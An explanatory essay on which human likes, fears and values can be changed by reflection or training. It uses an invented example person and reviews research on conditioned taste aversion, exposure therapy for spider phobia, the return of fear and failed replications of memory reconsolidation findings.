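# Which human values can be changed by reflection and training, and which resist

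## What does it mean for a value to be changeable, and how is it tested?

People's likes, fears and moral views change over a lifetime, and some of the change is deliberate. A person can acquire a taste for coffee, get over a fear of flying or accept a political opinion she used to despise. Other reactions persist no matter what she learns or how hard she tries to change them. Psychologists have studied both kinds of reaction in laboratories since at least the 1930s, often using mild electric shocks and, later, pictures of spiders. The findings matter to philosophers because several theories equate what is good for people with what they would want after careful thought, which may not change everything they want.

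Ruth, an invented example, once ate prawns at a wedding and spent the night vomiting. The smell of prawns still makes her feel sick, although her doctor traced the illness to a virus that half the guests had caught. She is so afraid of spiders that she won't go into her own cellar. She enjoys meat, especially lamb, but has recently begun to think she shouldn't eat it. She also believes that immigrants who entered her country illegally deserve no help from the state. If Ruth wanted to be rid of all four reactions, which could she change by trying?

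Ruth's opinion about immigrants won't necessarily change first, even though it rests on beliefs that evidence can change, because people often defend political opinions against evidence. Her disgust won't necessarily change last, even though it persists when she already knows the relevant fact, because some people learn to eat foods that once revolted them. To test which reactions change more easily, we first need to establish what kind of thing each reaction is, what Ruth would do to try to change it, and what would count as success.

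### Liking, preferring, fearing, valuing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, so Ruth's preferences about dinner depend on what else is on the menu. Liking is how pleasant she finds the thing itself. Zellner (2007), in *Contextual Influences On Liking and Preference*, distinguishes the two and reviews evidence that context affects both. They can also change separately, as Ruth might order lentils instead of lamb because of what she now thinks about animals, but still like lamb as much as before.

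Fear is harder to define, because researchers have used the word for a feeling, for a racing heart and for running away. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, want to reserve it for the feeling and call the rest threat responses. But the neuroscientists Fanselow and Pennington hold that a single brain structure, the amygdala, generates all three, and that what people report is the noisiest measure of its activity. In ordinary use, fear means the feeling, and this definition has the advantage of leaving open whether bodily and behavioural responses accompany it.

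A value can also be something a person stands behind. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) separates wanting from valuing. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Wanting and valuing can also differ outside moments of rage. Watson describes someone whose upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce that persists after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. He expresses the aversion in moral language ("divorce is wicked"), but on Watson's account it is no more one of his values than hunger is.

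By this standard, Ruth's fear of spiders is not one of her values. Neither is her disgust at prawns, since she thinks they are good food. Her view about immigrants is a value if she would defend it when calm. Her liking for lamb is harder to classify because, as Watson points out, people value some activities, such as eating, only because they have the appetite for them, and they may count losing the appetite as a real loss. If Ruth gives up meat but still sees some good in eating a roast, she resembles Watson's celibate, who gives up one good for the sake of a better one.

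Disowning a reaction may not stop it from being part of a person, though. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper Watson criticises, imagined a drug addict who hates his craving and can say that "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt explained this by the addict's second-order volition, his wish that a different desire should win. Watson replies that this wish is just one more desire competing with the others, and that what matters is the addict's judgement of what is worth doing. T. M. Scanlon notes that a desire might also be truly part of someone because of its role in her life, whether or not she adopted it freely. A lifelong dread that has shaped where Ruth lives and how she travels might qualify. Philosophers have not settled what makes a reaction part of a person, and the answer bears on how much a stubborn reaction should count.

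### Ways of changing

Some preferences depend on a belief and disappear if the belief does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and she may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. Reflection here means taking in facts and arguments and thinking them through, without new direct experience of the thing valued. Ruth reflects when she reads about slaughterhouses or about why people cross borders, and when she reminds herself about the virus.

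Training is repeated experience arranged to change a reaction. Ruth could try exposure, where she meets the thing she reacts to and nothing bad follows, by eating prawns and staying well or sitting near a spider that does nothing. She could try a new pairing, such as having the prawn flavour together with something she loves. Or she could practise, which trains what she does regardless of how she feels, by going down to the cellar every evening and staying there, or cooking without meat until it becomes routine.

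Reflection and training overlap. A film about a slaughterhouse conveys facts, but it also pairs meat with blood and noise, perhaps many times in an hour. If Ruth can't bring herself to eat lamb afterwards, it would take some work to find out whether an argument persuaded her or the pairing conditioned her.

Much change happens without deliberate effort. The encyclopedia's list of influences includes habit, parents and the imitation of others, as well as age, hormones and blood sugar. Testing whether deliberate effort works therefore requires a comparison group that made no such effort, or researchers will mistake changes that would have happened anyway for successes. People also can't always control a change they began deliberately. Watson remarks in a footnote that someone may set out to cultivate an appetite, but the resulting desire can then persist whatever she values, which he compares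 to jumping from an airplane.

### Conditioning and extinction in one experiment

Most laboratory work on training is based on one procedure, and Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021) ran a clear version of it with 73 young adults in *Measuring fear*. Each participant wore a wrist electrode, set to give an unpleasant but not painful shock, and watched a large and a small orange circle appear on a screen. One circle ended with a shock on 9 of its 12 showings, while the other never did. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus, the event that is bad without any learning. The circle paired with it is the conditioned stimulus, a cue that comes to provoke a reaction because something good or bad followed it. The harmless circle is a control, and subtracting the response to it from the response to the other circle removes whatever people do when any circle appears.

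Each time a circle appeared, participants rated their expectancy, meaning how sure they were that a shock was coming, from 1 to 9. By the last third of the shock phase, the ratings for the two circles differed by 6.59 points out of a possible 8. After a ten-minute break, the experimenters began extinction, which weakens a learned reaction by repeatedly presenting the cue without the bad event. Participants saw each circle 24 more times with no shocks. The expectancy gap fell to 2.07 in the first third of these showings and to 0.14 in the last. The gap in sweating, measured by the skin's electrical conductance, also shrank to about zero.

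The experimenters also asked participants to rate how unhappy, afraid and anxious each circle made them feel, before the first shock and again after extinction. The average of these ratings is a rough measure of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the cue itself feels, apart from what a person expects to follow it. It is rough because one of the three ratings is of fear itself. The two circles differed by only −0.02 points at the start and by 2.99 at the end. People who had almost stopped expecting a shock still felt worse about the circle that used to come before one. The experimenters took no ratings between the two phases, so the dislike may have been stronger before extinction and partly faded, but much of it remained.

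An experiment like this can't separate the effect of exposure from that of information, because 24 showings of the cue without a shock also teach people that the shocks have stopped. To do that, psychologists use instructed extinction, a method whose history *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) traces back to 1937. After the last shock, the experimenter tells half the participants that no more will come, and often removes the electrode. The experimenter makes a similar visit to the other half but doesn't tell them this. If the groups respond differently the very next time they see the cue, the information alone caused the difference, so this is about as close as a laboratory gets to testing reflection without training.

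### Four tests of a real change

A preference or value is changeable if deliberate effort changes it noticeably and lastingly, in behaviour as well as in words. It is resistant if such effort leaves it largely unchanged, or if it later reverts. The line between the two is not sharp, and a preference or value can easily pass some of the four tests below and fail others.

The first thing to measure is the size of the change. Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around an average). In the ratings of the circles, for example, the gap in dislike went from −0.02 to 2.99, a change of 3.01 points. The standard deviations were 1.38 before and 2.17 after, and the square root of the average of their squares is 1.82. Dividing 3.01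 by 1.82 gives about 1.7. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a very large effect. For two separate groups with bell-shaped scores, 0.5 means that the average treated person scores above about 69 percent of the untreated.

The choice of divisor can change an effect size considerably. Dividing the same 3.01 points by the spread of the participants' individual changes lowers it to about 1.1. Effect sizes from studies with different designs are therefore only loosely comparable. They also don't measure importance, since a large effect can be a change in how people feel about an orange circle.

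Many apparent successes do not last. According to Luck and Lipp, extinction creates a second memory alongside the original rather than erasing it, and the original can resurface. Psychologists call the return of an extinguished fear with the passage of time "spontaneous recovery". Luck and Lipp cite a 1999 estimate that one third to two thirds of patients relapse within eight years of successful treatment for anxiety. A study that stopped measuring at the final session would miss these relapses.

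The second memory is also tied to the place where it formed, so its transfer to other settings has to be tested separately. Fear can return when the person meets the cue somewhere new (renewal) or after a fresh, unannounced shock (reinstatement). These two effects and spontaneous recovery are together called the return of fear. Constantinou and colleagues showed the circles against a garden during the shocks and a living room during extinction, so that they could test for renewal a day later. Ruth, for example, might learn to sit calmly beside a spider in a therapist's office but still be unable to open the cellar door at home.

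The last test is whether self-reports, bodily responses and behaviour agree, and often they don't. Even in the most optimistic estimates that Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues report, people's reports of fear share only 27 to 28 percent of their variation with the other measures, a correlation of roughly 0.5. Beta-blockers can slow a pounding heart without reducing anxiety. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* describes people who became less avoidant of the thing they feared without reporting less fear. The meta-analysis *Psychological Interventions for the Fear of Public Speaking* found that therapy appeared less beneficial the more a study relied on bodily and behavioural measures instead of questionnaires.

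The patients were not necessarily flattering their therapists. Outside observers may grade a nervous speech more harshly than the speaker does, and the measures may be picking up different things. Sweating, for example, rises before any event that matters to a person, pleasant or not. The measures can also disagree because of timing, since some patients become calmer in body and conduct before they say they feel less afraid. Bodily measures reveal little about moral opinions, so researchers have to rely mainly on conduct. If Ruth tells an interviewer that she has changed her mind about immigrants, the relevant evidence is how she votes or whom she helps.

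### Why theories of ideal reflection depend on the answer

Idealized reflection accounts hold that what is good for people, or what they truly value, is what they would want after thinking under ideal conditions. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) offers one such account, on which a value is the kind of thing that people would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis lists which conditions are ideal as a question that still needs an answer. A formulation by Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. These conditions involve only reflection, not training. Ruth could meet all of them and still gag at prawns, and her aversion would then count as a considered preference even though she would gladly be rid of it. A theorist who includes a course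 of exposure among the ideal conditions has to say which course, because different courses might leave her with different tastes. Proposals that an AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and further developed, face the same choice.

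## Can knowing the facts undo a taste aversion?

Ruth's reaction to prawns is a conditioned taste aversion, a learned dislike of a food that a person or animal ate before falling ill. The taste is the conditioned stimulus and the illness is the unconditioned stimulus. This is the same structure as learning that an orange circle precedes a shock, but taste aversions are learned much faster and across much longer delays between the two stimuli.

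The American psychologist John Garcia came across taste aversion in the early 1950s while studying radiation sickness in rats for the US Navy, according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015). His rats refused water from the plastic bottles they had used before getting sick, but drank readily from glass. Garcia guessed that the plastic had given the water a taste. To test this, he let rats drink a saccharin solution while they were being irradiated, and after that single pairing they avoided saccharin for more than a month. In later work, rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the injection that sickened them came 75 minutes after the drink.

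Lin, Arthurs and Reilly (2016), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, report strong aversions in animals when illness followed the taste by one to six hours. In questionnaires, people have described aversions to food they ate up to seven hours before feeling ill. With most other cues, a gap of more than a few seconds slows learning considerably. Poison takes time to act, so an animal that could only connect events seconds apart would never learn which food had hurt it.

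Garcia's best-known experiment, published with Robert Koelling in 1966, tested whether rats connect all cues equally readily with illness or pain. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered saccharin-flavoured water and also set off a flashing light and a clicker. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill with radiation or poison and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Afterwards they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but went on drinking plain water accompanied by the light and noise. The shocked rats did the opposite. Since every rat had met the same combination of cues, the rats must connect tastes more readily with sickness, and sights and sounds more readily with external pain. This contradicted the prevailing theory that all cues and consequences were equally easy to connect, and several journals rejected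 the paper.

Animals can learn a taste aversion even if they are unconscious when they become ill. In several experiments, researchers let animals taste something, then anaesthetized them and made them ill, and the animals still avoided the taste later. Lin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is "blind to the origin of the US" (the unconditioned stimulus, here the sickness), meaning that it connects a taste with any sickness that follows, whatever caused it. Motion sickness, strong magnetic fields, running and swimming can all produce an aversion. This is useful to a wild animal because nearly all the poison it encounters comes in through the mouth. It loses one kind of food if it avoids something safe by mistake, but it may die if it fails to avoid a poison.

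These experiments show that an aversion can form without any belief about its cause. They can't test whether a correct belief would weaken it, because rats can't be told that the saccharin was harmless.

### Patients who know what made them ill

Chemotherapy comes closer to a test, because patients know that the drugs make them sick. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes the first experiment of this kind, which Bernstein, a psychologist, published in 1978. She gave some children an ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, shortly before a drug that causes nausea or vomiting. Other children played with a toy before the same sort of drug. A third group ate the ice cream but received either a drug that doesn't upset the gut or no drug.

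Two to four weeks later, Bernstein offered the 41 children the ice cream again. *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* (Curtis, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 21 percent of those who had eaten the ice cream before a nauseating drug chose it, compared with 67 percent of those who had never tasted it and 73 percent of those who had eaten it without getting a nauseating drug. Months later, Bernstein let the children choose between Mapletoff and another odd flavour, Hawaiian Delight. Those with the bad experience ate as much ice cream as the rest but avoided the Mapletoff, so they hadn't gone off ice cream in general.

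A small child may not understand what a drug does, but Bernstein later obtained similar results with adults. In *Development of food aversions during illness*, Bernstein (1994) writes that such aversions "seem to defy cognition", because people develop them while clearly aware that the food did not make them sick. The same happens to people who catch stomach flu after a meal, which is Ruth's situation.

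These studies show that knowing the cause is not enough to prevent an aversion. Knowing might still have made the aversions milder, and the studies can't rule this out because Bernstein did not compare patients who knew the cause with patients who blamed the food. Curtis and colleagues also gave two of the studies of children, from 1978 and 1982, their lowest quality rating, partly because of how the researchers selected the children and because nobody was blinded to the treatment.

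In their 1982 study, Bernstein and her colleagues looked at foods the children already ate at home. They asked 84 patients about their diet before treatment and again at least a week later. They counted an aversion if a child had stopped preferring a food eaten before the session, actively disliked it or no longer listed it. By this measure, 62.5 percent of the children on gut-toxic drugs developed aversions, but so did 35.4 percent of the controls. Because children go off foods for many reasons and this loose definition includes many such cases, the difference of 27 percentage points is a better estimate of the nauseating drugs' effect than the 62.5 percent.

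An unfamiliar food is much more likely than a familiar one to become the target of an aversion, so Bernstein's group used the unusual ice cream as a "scapegoat". Children who ate it before gut-toxic chemotherapy developed no more aversions to their normal foods than the controls did. *Preferencias y aversiones alimentarias* (Garcia and Bach, 1999) reports that a sweet eaten between the meal and the treatment can have the same effect. The remedy researchers devised for these patients was a decoy food rather than a better explanation of where the nausea came from.

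Aversions are still common among cancer patients, though most don't get them. For *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer* (2024), Suka, Katsube and colleagues followed 243 outpatients at a Tokyo hospital for up to a year. Fifty-six (23 percent) came to dislike and avoid at least one food, most often rice or bread, typically about six weeks after starting treatment. Earlier estimates ranged from 21 to 62 percent, and better anti-nausea care and gentler drugs may explain why the Tokyo figure is near the bottom of that range. In Brazil, *Diet Quality Influences the Occurrence of Food Aversions in Women* (Reitz, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reports aversions in 24 of 73 women treated for breast cancer, most often to red meat. The Tokyo patients with aversions lost 0.87 kilograms on average, while the others' weight hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues note that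 in extreme cases patients postpone or abandon treatment.

### How long aversions last and what ends them

None of the Tokyo patients who began avoiding a food went back to it during the survey. This is limited evidence that aversions persist, because the patients answered the questionnaire during their infusions and many of them may have been getting sick repeatedly. Other researchers have seen aversions fade in some chemotherapy patients within a few months.

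The evidence on people who were ill only once comes mostly from what they remember. Garb and Stunkard surveyed 696 people for *Taste Aversions in Man* (1974) and linked 87 percent of aversions to stomach or bowel illness. A single pairing of a food with illness was enough to produce aversions that lasted many years. Aversions most often began between the ages of 6 and 12, when prevalence was 30 percent, and prevalence fell steadily to 6 percent after age 60. Older people may have got over their aversions or forgotten them. People also remember a dramatic aversion better than one that wore off in two weeks, which would make aversions look more durable than they are.

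An aversion can last because the person never eats the food again, and so never has an experience that might weaken the aversion. In animals, eating the food without falling ill does weaken it. In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, researchers conditioned mice to avoid salty water, then offered it twelve times in a row at the start of a session, which led the thirsty mice to drink a lot of it. Four of the mice repeated this for two more days, and by the end they drank as much salty water as they had before the conditioning.

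It may have to be the same food, however. *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion* describes animals that became so ill after tasting saccharin that three days later they avoided salt as well. Presenting salt once reduced their aversion to it, but they still strongly avoided saccharin. If people are similar, Ruth could learn to enjoy crab again and still be unable to eat prawns.

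Garcia and Bach could find only three studies on treating taste aversions in people. In one, from 1988, the psychologist Padmal De Silva had five people eat the foods they avoided in gradual steps, while the therapist ate them too and praised their progress. Four of the five ate the foods more often and liked them more, and the improvement was still there six months later. Another study describes a patient who disliked 101 of 136 foods and lived mainly on potatoes, eggs and fruit. After 16 sessions of controlled breathing, gradual exposure and work on his negative thoughts, he ate most of the foods more often, and he had improved slightly more at twelve months.

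Neither result is strong evidence about Ruth. De Silva had no untreated comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the patients would have recovered anyway. The man with 101 aversions had never tasted some of the foods, so a bad meal can't have been the whole cause, and his treatment combined exposure with reasoning about his thoughts. Still, the human cases are consistent with the animal work, and De Silva's patients showed lasting changes in both liking and behaviour.

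### The hummus trial

One recent experiment appears to show that facts alone can undo a taste aversion. In *Reversal of Conditioned Food Aversion Using a Cognitive Intervention*, Nieto, Livovsky and Azpiroz (2023) recruited 12 healthy women who liked hummus and told them that the study compared recipes. The women ate 200 grams of hummus on each of four consecutive days. The first day's hummus was ordinary, and they enjoyed it. On the second day, the researchers coloured the hummus pink and added about 31 grams of lard, which the women couldn't taste but which left them overfull and mildly uncomfortable. On the third day, the hummus was still pink but had its normal fat content. The women liked it less, wanted less of it and felt worse afterwards than on the first day, although it was essentially the same food.

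Before the fourth meal, the researchers told six of the women that the second day's hummus had contained hidden fat and a colouring, and that the third day's had contained only the colouring. They told the other six nothing. Everyone then ate the original, uncoloured hummus.

The women rated how they felt at intervals during each meal and for an hour after it. The researchers multiplied each rating by the minutes it covered and added the results, so the totals reflect both how good the women felt and for how long. In the group that later heard the truth, digestive wellbeing fell by 260 points between the first and third days, then rose by 249 after the disclosure. In the uninformed group it fell by another 25. Liking rose by 59 points with disclosure and fell by 25 without it, and the results for wanting were similar.

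With six women per group, these figures are very imprecise, and striking results from small trials often shrink when somebody repeats the trial. The main outcomes were all the women's own ratings, and those who had just learned that the hummus was fine could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Because the portions were fixed, nobody measured whether these women would have chosen to eat more. The trial ended that day, so it can't show whether the recovery lasted.

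The uninformed women ate a harmless portion of hummus on the third day and another on the fourth, yet they liked it less each time. Nieto and colleagues suggest that eating it again had reinforced the aversion. Boredom is another possibility, since the women were given 200 grams of hummus four days in a row. Either way, two harmless portions did not end their dislike, so eating the food again may take longer to work than hearing the facts, at least when the dislike is this mild.

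The dislike was very mild and only two days old when the researchers tried to remove it. None of the women had significant nausea, and the researchers say the procedure "did not induce real taste aversion". They leave open whether the same approach would work on a stronger or older aversion.

### Did the disclosure correct a belief?

The women in the hummus trial had felt bad after eating hummus. They knew that the recipes varied, and nobody had mentioned lard, so they could reasonably have concluded that hummus, or this hummus, disagreed with them. The disclosure gave them a better explanation. Chemotherapy patients never believed that the ice cream had made them ill, so there was no such mistake to correct.

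In a survey that Bernstein describes, Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin asked people with food allergies about the foods they avoided. People whose allergy caused nausea disliked the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores liked it as much as ever and wished they could eat it. Someone who avoids strawberries because she believes they will give her hives would presumably be delighted to eat some if a doctor convinced her that the allergy was gone. The same news might do little for a person who has come to find strawberries revolting.

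The hummus trial, like the hives cases, involved no nausea, which would explain why information worked. But the women reported liking the hummus less, whereas the people with hives still liked their forbidden foods. Expecting to feel bloated may make a meal less enjoyable without lastingly changing how much a person likes the food. This expectation seems especially likely to affect ratings of wellbeing in the hour after the meal, since a person who expects discomfort is likely to look for it.

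Another, simpler explanation is that almost anything can undo a weak aversion. People in the hummus trial and the chemotherapy studies differed in both what they believed and how ill they were, so comparing the studies can't show which difference matters. To separate the two, researchers could give volunteers a new food, make them all equally nauseous by spinning them in a chair, and tell half of them beforehand that the chair would cause the nausea. The other half would have to believe at first that the food was responsible, and learn the truth a few days later. If their aversion then fell only to the level of the people who had known all along, the part that disappeared would have depended on the false belief, and the nausea would have caused the rest.

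Ruth has known for years that a virus made her ill, yet the smell of prawns still makes her feel sick. Any part of her aversion that depended on blaming the prawns has probably gone already, so reminding herself again is unlikely to help. Knowing about the virus is still useful because it makes it reasonable for her to try eating a prawn. She would be foolish to attempt De Silva's gradual steps with a food that really had poisoned her.

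## Can a phobia be unlearned, and does the fear come back?

Ruth fears the spiders in her cellar even though she believes they are harmless. Many people with phobias likewise judge their own fear excessive but still avoid what they fear. People with a phobia of blood or injections may even refuse vaccines and routine medical care, according to *Living with a phobia* (2022), an article by two psychologists at the University of New South Wales. More facts about spiders would add little to what Ruth already believes, so the standard treatment relies mainly on training.

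The psychologists nevertheless describe the treatment as changing beliefs about how dangerous the feared thing is. Even a patient who thinks it is safe can have such beliefs to change, because what people believe can depend on how close they are to it. Upstairs, Ruth is sure that a house spider can't hurt her. With her hand a few inches from one, she may expect it to run up her sleeve, or expect to panic so badly that she faints. She can test those expectations by sitting next to a spider, but not by reading about spiders.

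### Three hours with a spider

In exposure therapy, a person gradually confronts what she fears, in safe conditions, without escaping. The Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst condensed this into a single session, which lasts three hours at most according to *One-session treatment of specific phobias* (2008). The therapist and patient work through a list of feared situations from the mildest to the worst, using each step to test what the patient thinks will happen. The therapist also demonstrates the steps, questions the patient's beliefs and encourages her progress. For example, a patient might look at a spider in a closed jar, predict that it will leap at her face if the lid comes off, and then take off the lid. *Coping changes the brain* describes a study in which 12 people with spider phobia went through 14 such steps with a live tarantula in two to three hours.

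The UNSW researchers combined 67 studies of exposure, with 1,758 adults and children, and found large reductions in fear and avoidance. A single session worked about as well as several and took an average of 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours for multiple sessions. These figures compare patients before and after treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened without it. Such recovery probably accounts for little of the improvement, since long-standing phobias rarely go away within a few hours. Randomized trials are a better check. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias*, a 2008 meta-analysis of such trials, found that exposure worked better than other treatments. In a few studies, 80 to 90 percent of patients responded to exposure to the real object, although patients who respond can still be somewhat afraid.

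*Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders in Youth* reviews six trials that directly compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions in adults. Anxiety fell in both groups in every trial. The trials had only 28 to 55 participants each, so they could have missed a modest difference, but a national British trial in children found that a single session worked as well as the usual course of therapy (Wright, Tindall and colleagues, 2022, *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*). NIHR's *One session CBT treatment effective for young people with phobias* adds that the single session cost less.

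Phobia treatment therefore does well on two of the tests of a real change, since its effects are large and patients will go closer to what they feared. Whether the change lasts is a harder test.

### A second memory beside the first

Mark Bouton, a psychologist who has studied extinction mainly in rats, argues that extinction adds a second memory instead of erasing the first. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), Bouton compares the extinguished cue to an ambiguous word, because the setting determines which of its two meanings comes to mind. Bouton's example is the shout "Fire!", which provokes one reaction in a cinema and another at a shooting range. What an animal learns first carries over easily to new places, but the later lesson that the cue is safe depends much more on where the animal learned it.

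Suppose Ruth finishes treatment for her fear of spiders in May, in the therapist's office, with a house spider walking across her hand. She sees no spiders all summer, and when she returns to the same office in September, she can't bring herself to open the spider's jar. This return of fear after time has passed is called spontaneous recovery. Bouton suggests that time is a kind of setting, so a memory of safety from May comes to mind less readily in September. In his laboratory, an animal's first response after a delay could be as strong as it had been at the end of conditioning, but the second usually wasn't, so Ruth might do well to try opening the jar again.

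Or she might go straight home from the office in May and freeze at the cellar door. This is called renewal. It is strongest in the place where the fear began, but it can also happen somewhere new. More practice in the office may not prevent it. Bouton and a colleague paired a cue with shock eight times, then presented it 84 times without shock in a different setting. The animals stopped showing fear after about 20 of these presentations, but the fear returned when they met the cue in the original setting. Other researchers have seen renewal after more than 160 presentations, and in one study 100 presentations prevented it no better than 20. Renewal also happens with taste aversions, so Ruth could learn to eat prawns in a clinic and still gag on them at a wedding.

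Suppose the cellar visits go well until a burglar surprises her there one night. Her fear of spiders could return even though the burglar had nothing to do with spiders. In Bouton's experiments on reinstatement, a few shocks without the cue brought back fear of the cue, but only if he gave the shocks in the place where he later tested the animals. The shocks made the animals afraid of the place, and there they again took the cue, which extinction had made ambiguous, as a sign of shock. Fear of the place had much less effect on their response to a cue that had never gone through extinction.

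If extinction had erased the first memory, there would be nothing left to return. Experiments by Cody Brooks also suggest that the second memory survives but fails to come to mind. Brooks presented a brief signal at various points during extinction and again just before the test. This reminder reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. Neuroscientists disagree about what happens in the brain, and *Memory engram stability and flexibility* cites studies in which extinction undid some of the changes that conditioning had made to connections between neurons. Bouton's results are compatible with partial but not complete erasure.

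### How often the fear returns in patients

*Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* reports that 19 to 62 percent of successfully treated patients have some return of fear. This range rests largely on old studies, and "some" return may be very slight, but the range overlaps with the older estimate of relapse among anxiety patients that Luck and Lipp cite. Better figures for phobias are scarce because few researchers keep following up with their patients. A meta-analysis by van Dis and colleagues, described in *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia Using Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, found too few good studies to establish what happens after six months.

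Fear may also be less likely to return after real treatment than after extinction in laboratory rats. Raeder, Merz and colleagues (2020), in *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure and exposure therapy outcome*, studied 53 people who sought treatment for spider phobia. They found no return of fear, as measured by questionnaires and by how close people would go to a spider, and a change of setting made no difference. However, people did report more fear at the closest distance.

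Some patients even keep improving after therapy ends. *Is Continued Improvement After Automated Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Spider Phobia* tracked people for a year after they had practised with simulated spiders. Those who reported more planned encounters with real spiders tended to improve more, while chance encounters made no difference. The data suggest that planned encounters reduced self-reported symptoms and that people with milder symptoms planned more encounters, but only in the first few months. The data did not suggest either effect for avoidance. A person who goes back to avoiding spiders after therapy loses the chance to learn that the spiders in her house are safe.

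### Exposure designed to surprise

If two memories compete, calming the patient by the end of the session may be the wrong goal. The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues instead base exposure therapy on inhibitory learning, which means strengthening the new memory so that it can suppress the old one. The patient states exactly what she fears will happen, and the therapist sets up an encounter that will contradict the prediction as clearly as possible. They then repeat this with different spiders and in different rooms, so that what she learns carries over beyond the therapist's office.

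Some evidence supports giving up calm as the goal of exposure. The heart-rate paper notes that neither the drop in fear during exposure nor the level at the end has consistently predicted whether fear returns. It is less certain that exposure works through surprise. Bouton's 2004 review, *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, treats a violated expectation as only one of four possible causes of extinction. Another is that the animal notices a new rate of shocks or rewards.

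One tactic from this research is to let the bad event happen occasionally during extinction. Bouton's group tested the equivalent with food, which they kept delivering after one in eight presentations of the signal. The animals' responses weakened less than in ordinary extinction. But when the experimenters resumed regular pairings, the responses returned more slowly, because the animals had learned that a single pairing didn't mean many more would follow. Being laughed at once or twice during therapy might similarly help someone who fears ridicule, but leave them feeling worse when therapy ends.

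The laboratory evidence for such tactics is stronger than the evidence that they reduce relapse in patients. Any advantage over good ordinary exposure would also be hard to show in a trial. Patients in Öst's session already predict disasters and see that they don't happen, so the two treatments would be rather similar, and detecting a difference would take many patients.

### The attempt to rewrite the original memory

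A more ambitious idea is to change the original fear memory. Since the late 1960s, experimenters have found that recalling a memory can make it vulnerable for a while. If they remind a rat of a feared cue and immediately give it certain drugs or an electric shock to the brain, the rat may later show no fear of the cue. The usual explanation is that the brain has to store a memory again after retrieving it, which is called reconsolidation, and that the treatment interrupts this. Extinction while the memory is vulnerable might therefore alter the old memory instead of adding a new one.

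In 2010, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* that a reminder shortly before extinction could keep a learned fear from returning in people. They paired a coloured square with mild shocks and extinguished the fear the next day. Twenty participants saw the square once, as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction. Another 23 saw it six hours before, which should have been too early to work, and 22 had no reminder. On the third day, the skin's sweating response to the square had returned in the last two groups but not in those reminded ten minutes before. A year later, the researchers gave new shocks to 19 of the 65 participants and saw the same pattern.

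If a single well-timed reminder could make extinction permanent, therapists could easily have added one to exposure therapy. Other laboratories got mixed results when they tried to repeat the finding. *Are fear memories erasable* describes two studies by Merel Kindt and Marieke Soeter in which the method failed with pictures of spiders, which are closer to what phobic people fear than coloured squares are.

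Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test, reported in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*. They registered their plan in advance and copied the original procedure with 124 people, a number chosen to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the average size in earlier human studies. Fear came back in both groups. Between the end of extinction and the next day, the gap in sweating between the square paired with shocks and the harmless one grew by 0.21 units in people who had received the reminder and by 0.16 in those who hadn't. The difference was small, statistically insignificant and opposite to the predicted effect, which was that the reminder would reduce the return of fear.

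Once they started collecting data, the researchers noticed that the published rules excluded far more people than the 2010 paper had reported. The paper had misdescribed how its authors decided whom to exclude. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data. In the first experiment, every difference between the groups depended on case-by-case judgements about whom to exclude. Under any consistent rule, fear returned to a very similar degree whether or not people had received the reminder. This removes most of the reason to believe the original result, although *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports newer findings that fit the reconsolidation account.

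Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam has tested a version in which participants take propranolol, a beta-blocker, just after the reminder. Its results have also been hard to reproduce. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce one of the laboratory's own findings. Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, tested 69 people with spider phobia, who faced a tarantula and then took either propranolol or a placebo. The drug led to a lasting reduction in fear only if participants met the spider again within days.

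### Are some fears built to last?

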